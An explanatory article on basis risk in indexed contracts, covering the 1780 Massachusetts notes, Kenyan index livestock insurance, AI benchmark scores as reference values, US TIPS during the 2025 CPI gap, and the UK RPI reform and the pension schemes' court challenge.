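# Basis risk in indexed obligations: inflation-linked bonds and AI evaluation scores

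## Basis risk and how obligations are indexed

Basis risk is the risk that a payment tied to a published number will not match the cost or loss it is meant to cover. The term comes from commodity trading, where the basis is the difference between a futures price and the cash price in a particular place. A merchant who sells wheat futures to protect the value of wheat in a local silo still loses money if the local price falls and the futures price does not.

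The same problem arises wherever a contract or rule ties a payment or a duty to a published number. That number is the reference value, and the body that calculates and publishes it is the administrator. The reference value for an inflation-linked bond is a price index, which is a published average of prices. Some insurance policies use satellite readings, and companies and governments have recently begun to use the test scores of artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

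### The Massachusetts notes of 1780

During the American Revolutionary War, Massachusetts paid its soldiers in paper money that was rapidly losing its value. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Fiscal Documents*, one Spanish silver dollar cost 7.24 paper dollars in January 1779 and 29.3 Massachusetts paper dollars a year later. In January 1780 the legislature agreed to make good the lost pay with a new kind of note. Each note bore 6% interest, and the sum due at maturity rose or fell with the price of a fixed basket: five bushels of corn, 68 and four-sevenths pounds of beef, ten pounds of sheep's wool and sixteen pounds of sole leather. The starting price of the basket was £130, so the state owed

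repayment = face value × (price of the basket at maturity ÷ £130), plus interest.

One surviving note, which appears in the University of Notre Dame's *Commodity Money*, promised to pay Thomas Roche £470 8s 9d on 1 March 1781. If the basket's price had tripled to £390 by then, Massachusetts would have owed him £1,411 6s 3d before interest. The economist Robert Shiller, in *The Invention of Inflation-Indexed Bonds in Early America* (2003), called these notes the world's first known inflation-indexed bonds.

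The E-Sylum's *Inflation-Indexed Bonds in Early America* (2024) explains that the odd quantities gave the four goods equal weight by value. Using several goods also protected both sides against a glut or a shortage in any one of them. But no soldier's family lived on exactly this basket. A household that spent heavily on rent or salt could see its costs rise faster than the price of corn and leather, and the note did not cover the difference.

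Massachusetts could have tied each soldier's payment to his own cost of living. It would then have had to audit thousands of households, argue with many of them, and rely on figures from people who stood to gain from high ones. The price of beef was much easier to check, and no single soldier could move it. Parties who index an obligation accept some mismatch in exchange for a number that is easy to obtain and hard to dispute.

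Someone still has to collect the prices that go into an index. In May 1780 the Massachusetts General Court's *State of Massachusetts-Bay. In the House of Representatives, May 5th, 1780* directed selectmen, the elected officers of the towns, to send in monthly average prices for the four goods. The state was therefore collecting the prices that determined how much it owed. Fisher (1913), in *The Tabular Standard in Massachusetts History*, recorded imperfect administration and few returns of official prices, and the state eventually refunded the notes and repealed the law. Shiller still judges the bonds a success, though people largely forgot the idea until the twentieth century.

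### Measuring the mismatch

Let L be the change in the holder's own cost over some period, and I the change in the index, with both in the same units. The basis is

B = L − I.

If a household's costs rise by 7% and its indexed income rises by 5%, the basis is two percentage points and the household bears the shortfall. A constant basis of two points would do little harm, because the parties could write "index plus two points" into the contract. The harm comes from unpredictable changes in the basis, so the usual measure of basis risk is the variance of the basis, B.

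A holder can sometimes choose how much indexed protection to buy. Suppose that for each unit of exposure to L the holder buys h units of a contract that pays I. What remains is L − hI. Write σL and σI for the standard deviations of L and I, and ρ for the correlation between them. Then

Var(L − hI) = σL² + h²σI² − 2hρσLσI.

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives 2hσI² − 2ρσLσI = 0, and so

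h = ρσL/σI.

This is the minimum-variance hedge ratio, which Prehn (2021) traces to work by Johnson in 1960. Heifner showed in 1972 that it equals the slope of a linear regression of the cash price on the futures price. Substituting h back into the variance leaves σL²(1 − ρ²), so even the best hedge leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the original variance.

Hedging leaves more risk than most people would guess. Suppose a pension fund's yearly costs have a standard deviation of £3 million. It can buy a contract whose payments have a standard deviation of £2 million and a correlation of 0.8 with those costs. The fund minimizes its variance by buying 0.8 × 3/2 = 1.2 contracts, which leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the original variance. The standard deviation is more relevant to the fund because it is in pounds, and it falls only to √0.36 = 60% of the original, from £3 million to £1.8 million. Halving the standard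 deviation would take a correlation of about 0.87.

Many obligations fix h. A rent or pension clause usually applies the index one for one, so h = 1 and the remaining variance is σL² + σI² − 2ρσLσI. Indexing then lowers the holder's risk only if σI is less than 2ρσL. When cost and index are equally volatile, the correlation must be above 0.5. At 0.4, the indexed holder faces 20% more variance than a holder without indexation.

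All these results depend on estimates of ρ, σL and σI from past data, so they will hold in the future only to the extent that the relationship between cost and index stays the same.

### Livestock insurance in Kenya

Measuring basis risk requires records of what individual holders lost, and indexed contracts exist largely to avoid collecting such records. A livestock insurance scheme in northern Kenya is a useful exception. Herders in the Marsabit district get most of their income from their animals, and drought is the main cause of livestock deaths. Ordinary insurance hardly exists there because an insurer would have to verify deaths across a vast area for very small policies. The scheme, which started in January 2010, instead bases payouts on a livestock death rate that a formula predicts from satellite measurements of vegetation. The insurer does not need to inspect carcasses, and herders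 cannot raise their own payouts by neglecting their animals.

Jensen, Barrett and Mude (2014), in *Basis Risk and the Welfare Gains from Index Insurance*, compared the index with the losses of 736 households over eight half-year seasons. They split the basis into two parts by inserting the average loss of all households in the same division, here written M:

L − I = (M − I) + (L − M).

M − I is design error, the amount by which the index differs from the group's losses. L − M is individual deviation, the amount by which one household's losses differ from the group's. The variance of the basis is the sum of the variances of these two terms plus twice their covariance.

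The index worked fairly well for the losses it could track, which were those shared across a division. *Index insurance quality and basis risk* (Jensen, Barrett and Mude, 2016), the published version of the study, found that insurance cut the risk from heavy division-wide losses by 63% on average, but policyholders kept 69% of their original risk from heavy losses. Most of that risk was not shared across the division. Some households lost many animals in seasons when their neighbours did not, and neither herd size nor any other household characteristic in the survey explained much of the difference.

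A better formula can reduce design error, such as the systematic bias that Jensen and colleagues identified, but not individual deviation. To reduce that deviation, the insurer would have to draw smaller groups, and the study suggests that this might help only partly. Replacing one region-wide group with 16 local ones more than doubled the average share of risk common to a group. But the common share stayed below 15% in five of the 16 localities, where even a perfect local index would have left most of the risk. Smaller groups also need more data, and each member has more influence on the group's average, which brings back some of the problems that indexing was meant to solve.

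These figures probably make index insurance in general look better than it is. The designers of the Kenyan scheme had a long record of household losses and fitted the formula to minimise basis risk, which is possible for few comparable schemes. The sample also left out households that had lost all their animals by the time of a survey round, so it probably understates the shocks.

### Payments that start at a threshold

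The Kenyan policy pays only when the predicted death rate exceeds 15%, a level that insurers call the strike. It covers the excess, so a prediction of 25% brings a payment worth 10% of the insured herd. With a threshold, a gap between predicted and actual losses can cause an error about whether any payment is due. If actual losses exceed 15% but the index does not, the policyholder wrongly receives nothing, which is a false negative. The reverse case is a false positive, in which the policyholder receives an unwarranted payment.

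Across 32 division-season pairs, Jensen and colleagues counted eight false positives (25%) and four false negatives (12.5%), so the index was on the wrong side of the strike more than a third of the time. These counts compare the index with the average loss in a division, so they reflect design error alone. A household whose losses differed from the average could get a wrong result even when the index was right about its division. Setting the strike anywhere between zero and 25% did not significantly change accuracy.

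The two errors do not cancel out. A false negative leaves a family without a payout after it has paid its premium and lost its animals. In 16 of 5,888 household-seasons, the premium pushed a household's net outcome below zero, which is worse than losing the whole herd uninsured. A false positive is a windfall, but premiums fund it, including those households paid when money was short.

The effect of an error also depends on what happens just past the threshold. The Kenyan payment starts from zero there and rises gradually, so a prediction of 16% when the truth is 14% causes a wrong payment of only 1% of the herd's value. If a rule instead releases a fixed sum or grants a licence at a pass mark, an error of a fraction of a point can decide whether the whole sum is paid or the licence is granted.

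### AI test scores as reference values

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, pieces of software to repair or documents to analyse. A program usually marks the answers, and that program is often a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. Benchmarks are attractive for much the same reason as satellite indices. A law firm would need months of trials with its own staff and files to learn what a model is worth to it, and the vendor might dispute the result. A score on a standard test is available within days. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such tests as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

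The earlier definitions take the same form here. L is the change in the system's value to the party who relies on it, and I is the change in its score, converted to money at the contract's price per point. L is harder to measure here than for a herd, because usefulness can't be counted the way dead goats can.

Design error is closely related to what evaluators call construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, warns that automatic marking can cause a mismatch between the test and the ability, because it encourages designers to test whatever a machine can easily score.

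The choice of questions is another source of error. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, also from 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the share of the fixed questions that a model gets right, from generalized accuracy, the share it would get right across the wider population of similar questions. In tests of 22 language models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A contract that pays a bonus for beating a rival on the fixed questions could therefore reward a lead that might not hold on new questions of the same kind.

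A composite index weights the scores of several AI benchmarks into one number, much as Massachusetts combined the prices of corn and leather. A current example is the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The evaluations are mainly in English and text-based, and the company cautions that the index may not apply directly to every use. A business that wants a model to answer customers in Japanese clearly has needs that differ from what this basket measures.

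Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 AI benchmarks. It estimates how hard each test is from the scores of models run on several of the tests, which places old and new tests on one scale. This allows comparisons over periods long enough for individual tests to saturate, meaning that leading systems all score too high for the test to separate them. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* concedes that a single number for capability is an over-simplification.

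Test questions can also leak, and a model that has seen them during training may score higher than it would on unseen ones. Some administrators therefore use a held-out test set, which developers cannot see. One component of the Artificial Analysis index uses 657 private office-automation tasks. NIST began a public programme of this kind in July 2026. Under its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. The programme began with three tests and results for a single model.

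Administrators in Marsabit did not need such secrecy, because a herder cannot change what a satellite records over a whole division. An AI developer, however, can train a model for the test, which may raise I without changing L. It is unclear how much of the bond market's experience with choosing, timing and replacing an index applies when the reference value is a test score.

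## US inflation-protected Treasury bonds and the missing price index of October 2025

The US Treasury has sold inflation-linked bonds called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) since 1997. They work much like the Massachusetts notes of 1780, but with a far larger basket. Their reference value is the US Consumer Price Index (CPI) for urban consumers, without seasonal adjustment, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produces. Britain's trouble with its inflation-linked bonds came mainly from the index it chose, while TIPS are more useful for studying timing and what happens when the index isn't published.

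### From the published index to the payment

Each bond has a fixed interest rate and a par amount, its original face value. The Treasury adjusts the principal for each calendar day, using a procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pt. 356, App. B* (2014).

The first step is to find the reference CPI for the day. On the first of a month, it equals the CPI for the third month before, so 1 October takes the July figure and 1 November takes the August figure. The days in between lie on a straight line joining the two. For day t of a month with D days,

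Ref CPI = A + (t − 1)/D × (B − A),

where A is the value for the first of that month and B the value for the first of the next. Dividing the result by the reference CPI on the bond's starting date gives the index ratio, and

adjusted principal = par × index ratio.

Every six months the holder receives half the annual interest rate multiplied by the adjusted principal, so the interest payments rise with prices too.

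One five-year bond with an interest rate of 0.125% matured on 15 October 2025. The CPI had been 323.048 in July and 323.976 in August, which gives

Ref CPI = 323.048 + 14/31 × (323.976 − 323.048) = 323.46710.

On the bond's starting date in October 2020, the reference CPI was 259.46997. The index ratio was therefore 1.24665, which matches the entry in the U.S. Treasury's *Ref CPI and Index Ratios for October 2025*. An investor with $10,000 of par received $12,466.50 in principal, plus a final interest payment of $7.79.

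Holders also have some protection against falling prices. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *31 C.F.R. Subpart D*, they receive the adjusted principal or the original par amount at maturity, whichever is greater. But the investment manager NISA points out that after a few years of inflation, the index ratio is so high that only severe deflation would bring the adjusted principal below par. For the bond above, the reference CPI would have had to fall by almost 20% from its final level. Someone who bought it second-hand in its last year therefore had practically no protection against a modest fall in prices.

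### What the three-month lag costs

Because the reference CPI describes prices about three months earlier, a holder is compensated for inflation in the three months before purchase and gets nothing for the last three months before maturity. Let P(t) be the price level at time t, measured in years, for an investor who buys at time 0 and holds the bond until time T. The growth in principal divided by the growth in prices is

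[P(T − ¼)/P(−¼)] ÷ [P(T)/P(0)] = [P(0)/P(−¼)] ÷ [P(T)/P(T − ¼)].

The right-hand side contains only inflation in the quarter before purchase and in the final quarter, so the lag costs the investor nothing if the two rates are equal.

Suppose inflation is running at 2% a year at purchase and 10% at maturity. The ratio is (1.02/1.10)^¼ = 0.981, a shortfall of about 1.9% of principal. An investor who needed $10,000 to keep up with prices would receive about $9,813. With the two rates reversed, the investor would gain about 1.9%. The gain or loss is roughly the lag in years times the change in the inflation rate, here ¼ × 8 = 2 percentage points. It doesn't depend on the length of the bond, so the same loss is trivial when spread over 30 years but serious over one.

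US inflation rose quickly in 2021, and the cost can be calculated from the starting values listed in the U.S. Treasury's *Ref CPI and Index Ratios for January 2026* (2025). Between 15 January 2021 and 15 January 2022, the reference CPI rose from 260.31619 to 277.20274, adding 6.5% to the principal of every TIPS. The reference CPI three months after each date is a better guide to prices on that date, and it rose 7.7%, from 262.25027 to 282.34640. An investor who bought a bond at the start of that year and held it to maturity at the end therefore fell about 1.1% behind prices, which is basis risk even for a household whose spending matches the CPI exactly.

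Investors who sell before maturity are less exposed, because buyers usually pay for inflation that has been published in the CPI but has not yet been added to the principal. NISA notes that inflation surprises therefore show up first in the bond's price.

Some older British bonds have a lag of eight months, which would raise the loss in the 2% and 10% example to about 4.9%. Even so, the San Francisco Fed's *Do Adjustment Lags Matter for Inflation-Indexed Bonds?* (2018) started from the hypothesis that pension funds have no material reason to value the two lags differently. Earlier research had found that investors ask for little compensation for inflation risk over periods shorter than a year. That is evidence about what investors expect when they buy, but they still bear the loss if inflation then jumps.

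The lag exists because prices take time to collect, while bonds change hands every day. A buyer on 5 April must pay the seller for the inflation built up by then, so both need to know that day's principal. With a three-month lag, the daily values for April depend on the CPI for January and February. The BLS normally publishes the February figure in March, and the U.S. Treasury's *Ref CPI and Index Ratios for April 2026* (2026) was ready on 11 March. With a two-month lag, the April values would depend on the March CPI, which normally comes out around mid-April, so nobody could calculate the exact principal for a trade on 5 April. For similar reasons, the Treasury uses the CPI as first reported even if the BLS later revises it.

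### The month without an index

*Phantom Figures* (O'Trakoun, 2025) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had published a monthly Consumer Price Index (CPI) without a break since January 1921. A lapse in funding then shut down much of the federal government from 1 October to 12 November 2025. According to the BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, the agency recalled some staff to finish the September index, for which it already had prices, and released it on 24 October. It did not survey prices for October. It could not collect them later because its surveys do not rely on people remembering old prices, and it lacked the staff to collect two months of data in the second half of November.

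The Treasury needed an October figure to value every TIPS from 2 December to 31 January. Its regulations already covered the problem. If the BLS has not reported a month's CPI by the end of the following month, the Treasury announces a substitute based on the last available 12-month change. When only one month is missing, the formula is

substitute = last CPI × (last CPI ÷ CPI 12 months before it)^(1/12).

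The twelfth root converts a year's inflation into an average monthly rate. If N months are missing, the exponent becomes N/12. The CPI was 315.301 in September 2024 and 324.800 in September 2025, so the October substitute was

324.800 × (324.800/315.301)^(1/12) = 324.800 × 1.002477 = 325.604.

The Treasury published this number on 26 November in *Treasury Uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* (2025), and ruled out replacing it even if the BLS later produced an actual October figure. The Treasury had never used the rule before.

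The substitute was probably a little high. It assumed that prices rose by 0.25% in October, but the published November index was 324.122, about 0.2% below September's. Prices without seasonal adjustment often weaken towards the end of the year, which a 12-month average doesn't capture. But the November index was itself biased downward, so it doesn't prove that the substitute was too high. David Enna, who writes the bond blog Tipswatch, guessed that 0.25% was close but said nobody would ever know for sure.

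This number affected the final payment on two TIPS that matured on 15 January 2026, because the reference CPI for that day gives October a weight of 17/31 and November a weight of 14/31. Shultz wrote in *TIPS Fallback Plan for First-ever Missed CPI Report* that the October adjustment would not matter for any maturing bond, but it affected both. One was a ten-year bond with an index ratio of 1.36751, so $10,000 of par returned $13,675.10. The rule for some inflation derivatives produced an October value 0.43 lower, which would have reduced this payment by about $10.

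For most other holders the error soon disappeared. The index ratio is the latest reference CPI divided by the starting one, so the months in between don't affect it, and October's substitute dropped out of the calculation on 1 February. The exception is a bond whose starting date fell within the two affected months, such as the new ten-year bond that the Treasury usually dates 15 January. The substitute stays in the denominator of that bond's index ratio until the bond matures. If the substitute was too high, the holder loses a tiny part of every payment.

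### A bond and its hedge on different numbers

In an inflation swap, one party pays a fixed rate and the other pays the rise in a price index. An investor who owns TIPS but wants fixed payments can use a swap to exchange the inflation payments for fixed ones. If both contracts use the CPI with the same lag, this hedge should have almost no basis risk. The missing October 2025 index created some basis risk because the two contracts could have different fallback rules for replacing it.

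The standard terms for these swaps come from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body. ISDA's *Guidance* (2023), written when an earlier shutdown threatened the September 2023 CPI, explains the two stages of its fallback. The parties first follow the rule of a related government bond, if the swap has one. Otherwise they calculate

substitute = CPI for the same month a year earlier × (last CPI ÷ CPI 12 months before it).

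The CPI for October 2024 was 315.664, so this formula gives 315.664 × 324.800/315.301 = 325.174, the value that The Dallas Express reported for inflation swaps. The Treasury's formula gave 325.604 from the same annual inflation rate. The swap formula can be rearranged as 324.800 × (315.664/315.301), which shows that it repeats the 0.12% rise of October 2024, including any seasonal effect. The Treasury's formula instead uses one-twelfth of a year's inflation. For an index without seasonal adjustment, the swap formula is arguably the better estimate.

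Only some swaps used the lower number. ISDA's *Determining Initial Reference Index for New Trades referencing CPI-U* (2025) explains that swaps agreed directly between two parties generally allow for a related bond and so follow the Treasury. Swaps that go through a clearing house, a firm that stands between buyer and seller and guarantees the trade, generally rule out a related bond, so they used the other formula.

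Suppose an investor held one of the bonds that matured on 15 January and had passed on its inflation payments through a cleared swap with the same lag and interpolation. The bond paid on a reference CPI of 324.93471, while the swap settled on 324.69890, so the investor gained about 0.07%, or $73,000 per $100 million of adjusted principal. Someone with the opposite position lost the same amount. These sums were small, but the Dallas Express reported that the gap between short-dated TIPS and related derivatives had widened in the weeks before the Treasury's announcement.

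The parties to a new swap had to write a starting index value into the contract. ISDA recommended the Treasury's number for trades from 28 November, whether cleared or not. Its chief executive, O'Malia (2025), wrote in *The CPI Quandary* that the working group expected any of the options to be neutral for prices. That makes sense, because parties to a new swap who know the starting value can adjust the fixed rate to suit it, although holders of existing swaps could not. The group mainly wanted everyone to use the same number.

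### Six months of low rents

The BLS still had to fill the October gap in its own calculations to produce a November index. Its standard procedure estimates a missing price from similar items collected in the same month, or uses the last known price if there are none. Because it had collected no October prices, the BLS carried September prices into October for most goods and services and compared them with the prices it collected in November. The November index therefore reflected the full change in these prices since September.

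Rents took longer to correct because the BLS divides its sample of homes into six panels and surveys each one twice a year. It uses the sixth root of a panel's six-month rent change as the current month's change. The October panel's last known rents were from April, so copying them forward produced a six-month change of zero. The November panel gave a normal monthly increase, but from a level that lacked October's increase. MNI's *US Inflation Insight* (2025) judged that the BLS's methods and the late collection period had pushed the November report down and would distort readings for months.

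When the BLS returned to the same panel in April 2026, it compared rents a year apart but still took the sixth root, so April's increase made up for the one missing in October. The index for tenants' rents rose by 0.49% in April, after 0.16% in March.

In May 2026, Mark Bowman and Craig Brown of the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a test of four other ways to fill the gap. The simplest copied November's rent change into October, and another averaged the changes for September and November. A third used the panel's average change since April 2021. The fourth randomly assigned each home a rise, a fall or no change, with probabilities based on past frequencies. They applied each method to tenants' rents and to owners' equivalent rent, which estimates what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes.

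All four methods gave higher rents than the published index from October to March. The published 12-month increase was too low by 0.25 to 0.55 percentage points for tenants' rents and by 0.28 to 0.61 points for owners' equivalent rent. In April all the versions returned to almost the same level. The methods that drew on years of higher rent inflation gave the largest gaps, so the study gives a range for the error but cannot identify the true October figure.

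A five-year TIPS that matured on 15 April 2026 missed the recovery because its final principal was based on the January and February CPI, both of which still contained the low rents. The two rent measures make up about a third of the CPI, so the whole index was probably 0.1% to 0.2% too low. On $10,000 of par, which had grown to about $12,430, that cost the holder roughly $12 to $25. Holders of longer bonds got the correction in June, when the April CPI began to affect their principal. Tipswatch's *U.S. inflation rose 0.5% in May* put the June increase in principal at 0.85%, though only part of that came from rents.

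Enna reported that the BLS could not give an annual inflation rate for October 2026 because it had no index for October 2025. If the October 2026 CPI had also been missing, the ISDA formula would have failed, because it starts from the published value for the same month a year earlier.

### Why the Treasury's fallback worked

The Treasury's rule worked, although the number it produced may have been slightly wrong. Investors could read the rule long before they needed it, and once the September CPI came out on 24 October, anyone could calculate the figure that the Treasury would announce a month later. A Barclays strategist said that markets had already priced it in, according to The Dallas Express, which took the remark from Trade Algo. A late-October Reuters report, reprinted as BIX Malaysia's *US govt shutdown may prompt first-ever inflation bond workaround*, quoted a Citi strategist who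 thought that uncertainty about the data was making TIPS cheap. But the yield on ten-year TIPS had hardly moved, and a JP Morgan strategist expected no effect on demand.

The rule also named the Treasury to apply it but left the Treasury almost nothing to decide. That was important because the Treasury owes the money. If it had chosen a method in November 2025, investors would have had good reason to ask whether it had picked a low number to save money. Similarly, the BLS said it carried rents forward, even though it considered unchanged rents unlikely, because a last-minute change of method could have looked like manipulation.

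The Treasury's formula did not specify how to round the substitute index, so ISDA recommended three decimal places to match the published CPI. More seriously, nobody had made sure that the swap market's fallback, which was also mechanical and written in advance, matched the rule for the bonds. Anyone drafting a fallback for an AI test score would face the same problem if several contracts used that score.

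Other parts of the Treasury's regulations leave much more to judgment. If the BLS discontinues the CPI, the Treasury must replace it with an "appropriate alternative index". The same applies if the Treasury Secretary judges that a fundamental change to the index, or a change made by law or executive order, materially harms investors. The Treasury must consult the BLS about the replacement, but no formula limits the choice, and the final decision belongs to the Secretary, who runs the department that pays the bondholders.

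## UK index-linked gilts and the flawed index they name

The UK government has sold inflation-linked bonds, called index-linked gilts, since 1981. Their payments depend on the Retail Prices Index (RPI), which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) calculates. The ONS has said for more than a decade that the RPI is a poor measure of inflation, but the government still had £692 billion of these bonds outstanding in June 2026, according to the UK Debt Management Office's *Quarterly Review* (2026). In 2030 the ONS will change how it calculates the RPI, and the wording of the bonds will stay the same.

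### Why the bonds name the RPI

In *R (BT Pension Scheme Trustees and others) v (1) UK Statistics Authority*, the High Court judge Holgate (2022) described how the government chose the RPI. In 1981 the RPI had a good reputation as a guide to the cost of living, state pensions already rose with it, and it came out every month. The government could have used an index of earnings, but that would have made its borrowing much more expensive.

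Anyone choosing an index has to consider how closely it follows the holder's costs, how often it is published, whether both sides already know and trust it, and what it will cost the payer. Familiarity tends to matter more over time. Employers and landlords wrote the RPI into pensions and leases, and pension funds bought RPI-linked gilts to match what they owed. By 2011 the Treasury doubted that gilts linked to a newer index would be cost-effective in the near term.

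Most of the later trouble came from two other criteria: who may change the index's method, and who bears the cost if the method turns out to be wrong.

### How the formula creates inflation

Statisticians build a price index from small groups of similar items, such as shirts from different shops. They rarely know how much people spend on each shirt, so they take an unweighted average of the price changes. For many of these groups the RPI uses the Carli formula, an arithmetic mean. The UK's newer Consumer Prices Index (CPI) mainly uses the Jevons formula, a geometric mean, and so does CPIH, which adds council tax and the housing costs of owner-occupiers. If r₁ to rₙ are the ratios of new prices to old ones,

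Carli = (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n and Jevons = (r₁ × … × rₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose two shirts each cost £10. A year later one costs £12.50 and the other £8, and after another year both cost £10 again. The Carli results are

first year: (1.25 + 0.80)/2 = 1.025

second year: (0.80 + 1.25)/2 = 1.025

both years linked: 1.025 × 1.025 = 1.0506.

The index shows 5.1% inflation, although both shirts cost what they did at the start. The Jevons formula gives √(1.25 × 0.80) = 1 in each year, so it shows none. A Carli index that compared the last prices directly with the first would also show none, but the RPI has to link years together because its basket changes every year. The UK Statistics Authority's *The use of unweighted indices in ONS's consumer price statistics* (2019) lists this disagreement between direct and linked results among the key points about the Carli formula. The Authority is the independent body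 that the ONS belongs to.

An arithmetic mean is never lower than a geometric mean of the same numbers, so Carli inflation is never lower than Jevons inflation. The gap is roughly half the variance of the price ratios. In the example, half the variance is 0.225²/2 = 0.0253, close to the actual gap of 0.025. Carli therefore distorts the index most when similar items have very different price changes. In 2010 the ONS made a routine improvement to its collection of clothing prices, which made the index worse by nearly doubling the effect of the formula, from about 0.5 to about 0.9 percentage points a year.

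ONS (2018) put the average effect at 0.7 percentage points a year. The RPI and the CPI also treat housing differently, and in 2017 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, estimated the total long-run gap between them at one percentage point. The gap varies a lot from year to year. In April 2025 the ONS reported annual inflation of 4.5% on the RPI, 4.1% on CPIH and 3.5% on the CPI.

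Some economists think the newer indices are at fault. Courtney (2016), in *Consumer Price Indices in the UK*, judged the RPI about as good as an index can be for raising wages and pensions, and attributed most of the gap between the RPI and the CPI to the CPI understating inflation. The ONS accepts that no straightforward test identifies the best formula, and the UK government acknowledges that the RPI has sometimes underestimated inflation. The shirt example is strong evidence against a linked Carli index, but it doesn't show that the whole gap is error. By 2012, though, the UK was the only one of 28 European countries that still used Carli in a national price index.

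### Why a known flaw stayed

In January 2013 the National Statistician, who heads the ONS, announced that the Carli formula did not meet international standards. She kept it in the RPI because investors and others with long contracts valued continuity. Two months later the UK Statistics Authority (2013) published a reassessment of the RPI and cancelled its status as a National Statistic, the official mark of quality, but the government continued to sell bonds linked to the index.

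Correcting the RPI would move money from bondholders to the Treasury. On £692 billion of debt, one percentage point of indexation is worth about £6.9 billion a year. Leaving the flaw in place also cost passengers and graduates money, because rail fares and student loan interest rose with the RPI. In 2019 a House of Lords committee called the bondholders' gain an "unwarranted windfall" and said the gap between the indices encouraged the government to "index shop", as when it moved benefits and public pensions to the lower CPI in 2011.

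The terms of the older gilts also made it harder to correct the RPI. Holders of gilts issued before July 2002 could demand early repayment if the Bank of England judged that a change to the index was fundamental and "materially detrimental" to them. They would have received the principal as indexed up to the repayment date, but nothing for the higher payments they had expected later. The Treasury risked having to refinance a large amount of debt at short notice.

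Until 2007 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, decided the scope and definition of the RPI. No other country gave a minister such control over its main price index. The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 gave the new UK Statistics Authority responsibility for the RPI but let the Chancellor veto any change that would trigger the early repayment clause. The National Statistician later complained that this rule was biased, because the Authority needed the Chancellor's consent for a fundamental change that lowered the RPI but not for one that raised it. The last gilt with the clause matures in 2030, so the veto will have no practical effect after that.

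Newer gilts have weaker protection. The terms introduced in 2002 let the Chancellor select a later index that measured retail prices. Some investors worried that he might switch while the RPI still existed, so since September 2005 the terms have allowed a replacement only if the RPI "ceases to be published". This restriction doesn't stop the Authority from changing how the RPI is calculated.

### The 2030 change and what it costs a holder

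In February 2019 the Authority's board decided to bring the data and methods of CPIH into the RPI. It would have preferred to abolish the RPI, but that needed an Act of Parliament, which the Chancellor declined to promote. The Chancellor also refused to allow the change before the last of the old gilts matured, so it will take effect in February 2030.

Nearly all the gilt holders who answered a public consultation in 2020 asked for compensation. One suggestion was to rewrite the bonds to pay the reformed RPI plus a fixed margin. The government refused, arguing that the bonds would still pay the RPI, as promised.

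The gilt with a 0.125% interest rate that matures in March 2068 shows how much is at stake. The UK Debt Management Office set its September 2026 interest payment at £0.104706 per £100 of original face value. Half a year's interest before indexation is £0.0625, so the index ratio is 0.104706/0.0625 = 1.6753, and £10,000 of face value has grown to £16,753. Suppose that the old RPI would have risen by 3% a year and the reformed one rises by 2.2%, a gap of 0.8 points. The lower rate applies for 38 years, so the final payment shrinks to

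(1.022/1.030)^38 = 0.744

of what it would have been. The holder receives about £42,500 in 2068 instead of £57,100, a loss of 26%. If the gap were a full point, the loss would be 31%.

Unlike the cost of an indexation lag, this loss builds up every year. On the same assumptions, a gilt that matures three years after the change loses 2.3%, while one that matures in March 2073 loses 28%. Those who owned the bonds when investors learned of the reform bear the loss, because later buyers could pay a lower price.

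Whether these holders lost any protection against inflation depends on the dispute about the formula. If CPIH is accurate, the bonds will still keep up with prices after 2030, and holders lose a surplus they had expected and probably paid for. If Courtney is right, the bonds will fall behind prices.

### The pension schemes' court challenge

Trustees of the BT, Marks and Spencer and Ford pension schemes asked the High Court to overturn the decision. The High Court (2022) cited an estimate that the reform had cut the value of the affected gilts by £90 billion to £100 billion. The reform also reduced what schemes owed on RPI-linked pensions, but not always by as much. The BT scheme estimated that its assets had fallen by £3.7 billion and its RPI-linked liabilities by £2.8 billion, leaving it about £1 billion worse off. Schemes had also bought RPI-linked gilts to cover CPI-linked pensions, because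 there were too few CPI-linked investments.

The trustees argued that the Authority was really abolishing the RPI and giving its name to CPIH. They said this was unlawful because the 2007 Act requires the Authority to publish the RPI every month. The government's lawyers replied that the Act plainly allows "fundamental" changes, and asked which features of the RPI even a fundamental change could not alter. The trustees had no good answer, and they had already conceded that the Authority could replace Carli with Jevons, which would remove most of the gap, and that it could design a new index and adopt it as the RPI. Holgate could see no reason why the Authority could adopt a newly designed index but not an existing one with a track record.

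The trustees also objected that the Authority had considered only statistical matters and ignored the effects on pension funds and pensioners. If the Authority didn't consider these effects, they said, nobody would. Holgate answered that the Authority would then have to weigh the interests of passengers, students and taxpayers too. Parliament had not equipped it to settle such conflicts, and trying to do so would damage its independence. In his view, the people who choose an index for a contract are responsible for that choice.

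The trustees' last argument was that the bonds' 2005 clause protected the return linked to the old measure of inflation, so the reform should count as the end of the RPI and oblige the Chancellor to choose a replacement. Holgate held that the clause provides a replacement only if there is no RPI to use, and that it doesn't guarantee any rate of return. He declared that the 2030 change would not trigger it.

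The trustees had a stronger case on fairness than on law. In 2013 the ONS had kept the formula partly for investors like them, and the Authority then reversed that policy without consulting anyone on whether to do so. Holgate thought holders had known since 2012 that the flaw was hurting other people and had no good reason to expect the flaw to last. He asked whether people who gained from an index that was too low would have been entitled to be consulted before the Authority corrected it.

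He dismissed the claim on 1 September 2022 and refused permission to appeal. The BT Pension Scheme's *RPI Judicial Review update* (2022) announced that the trustees would not take the case to the Court of Appeal.

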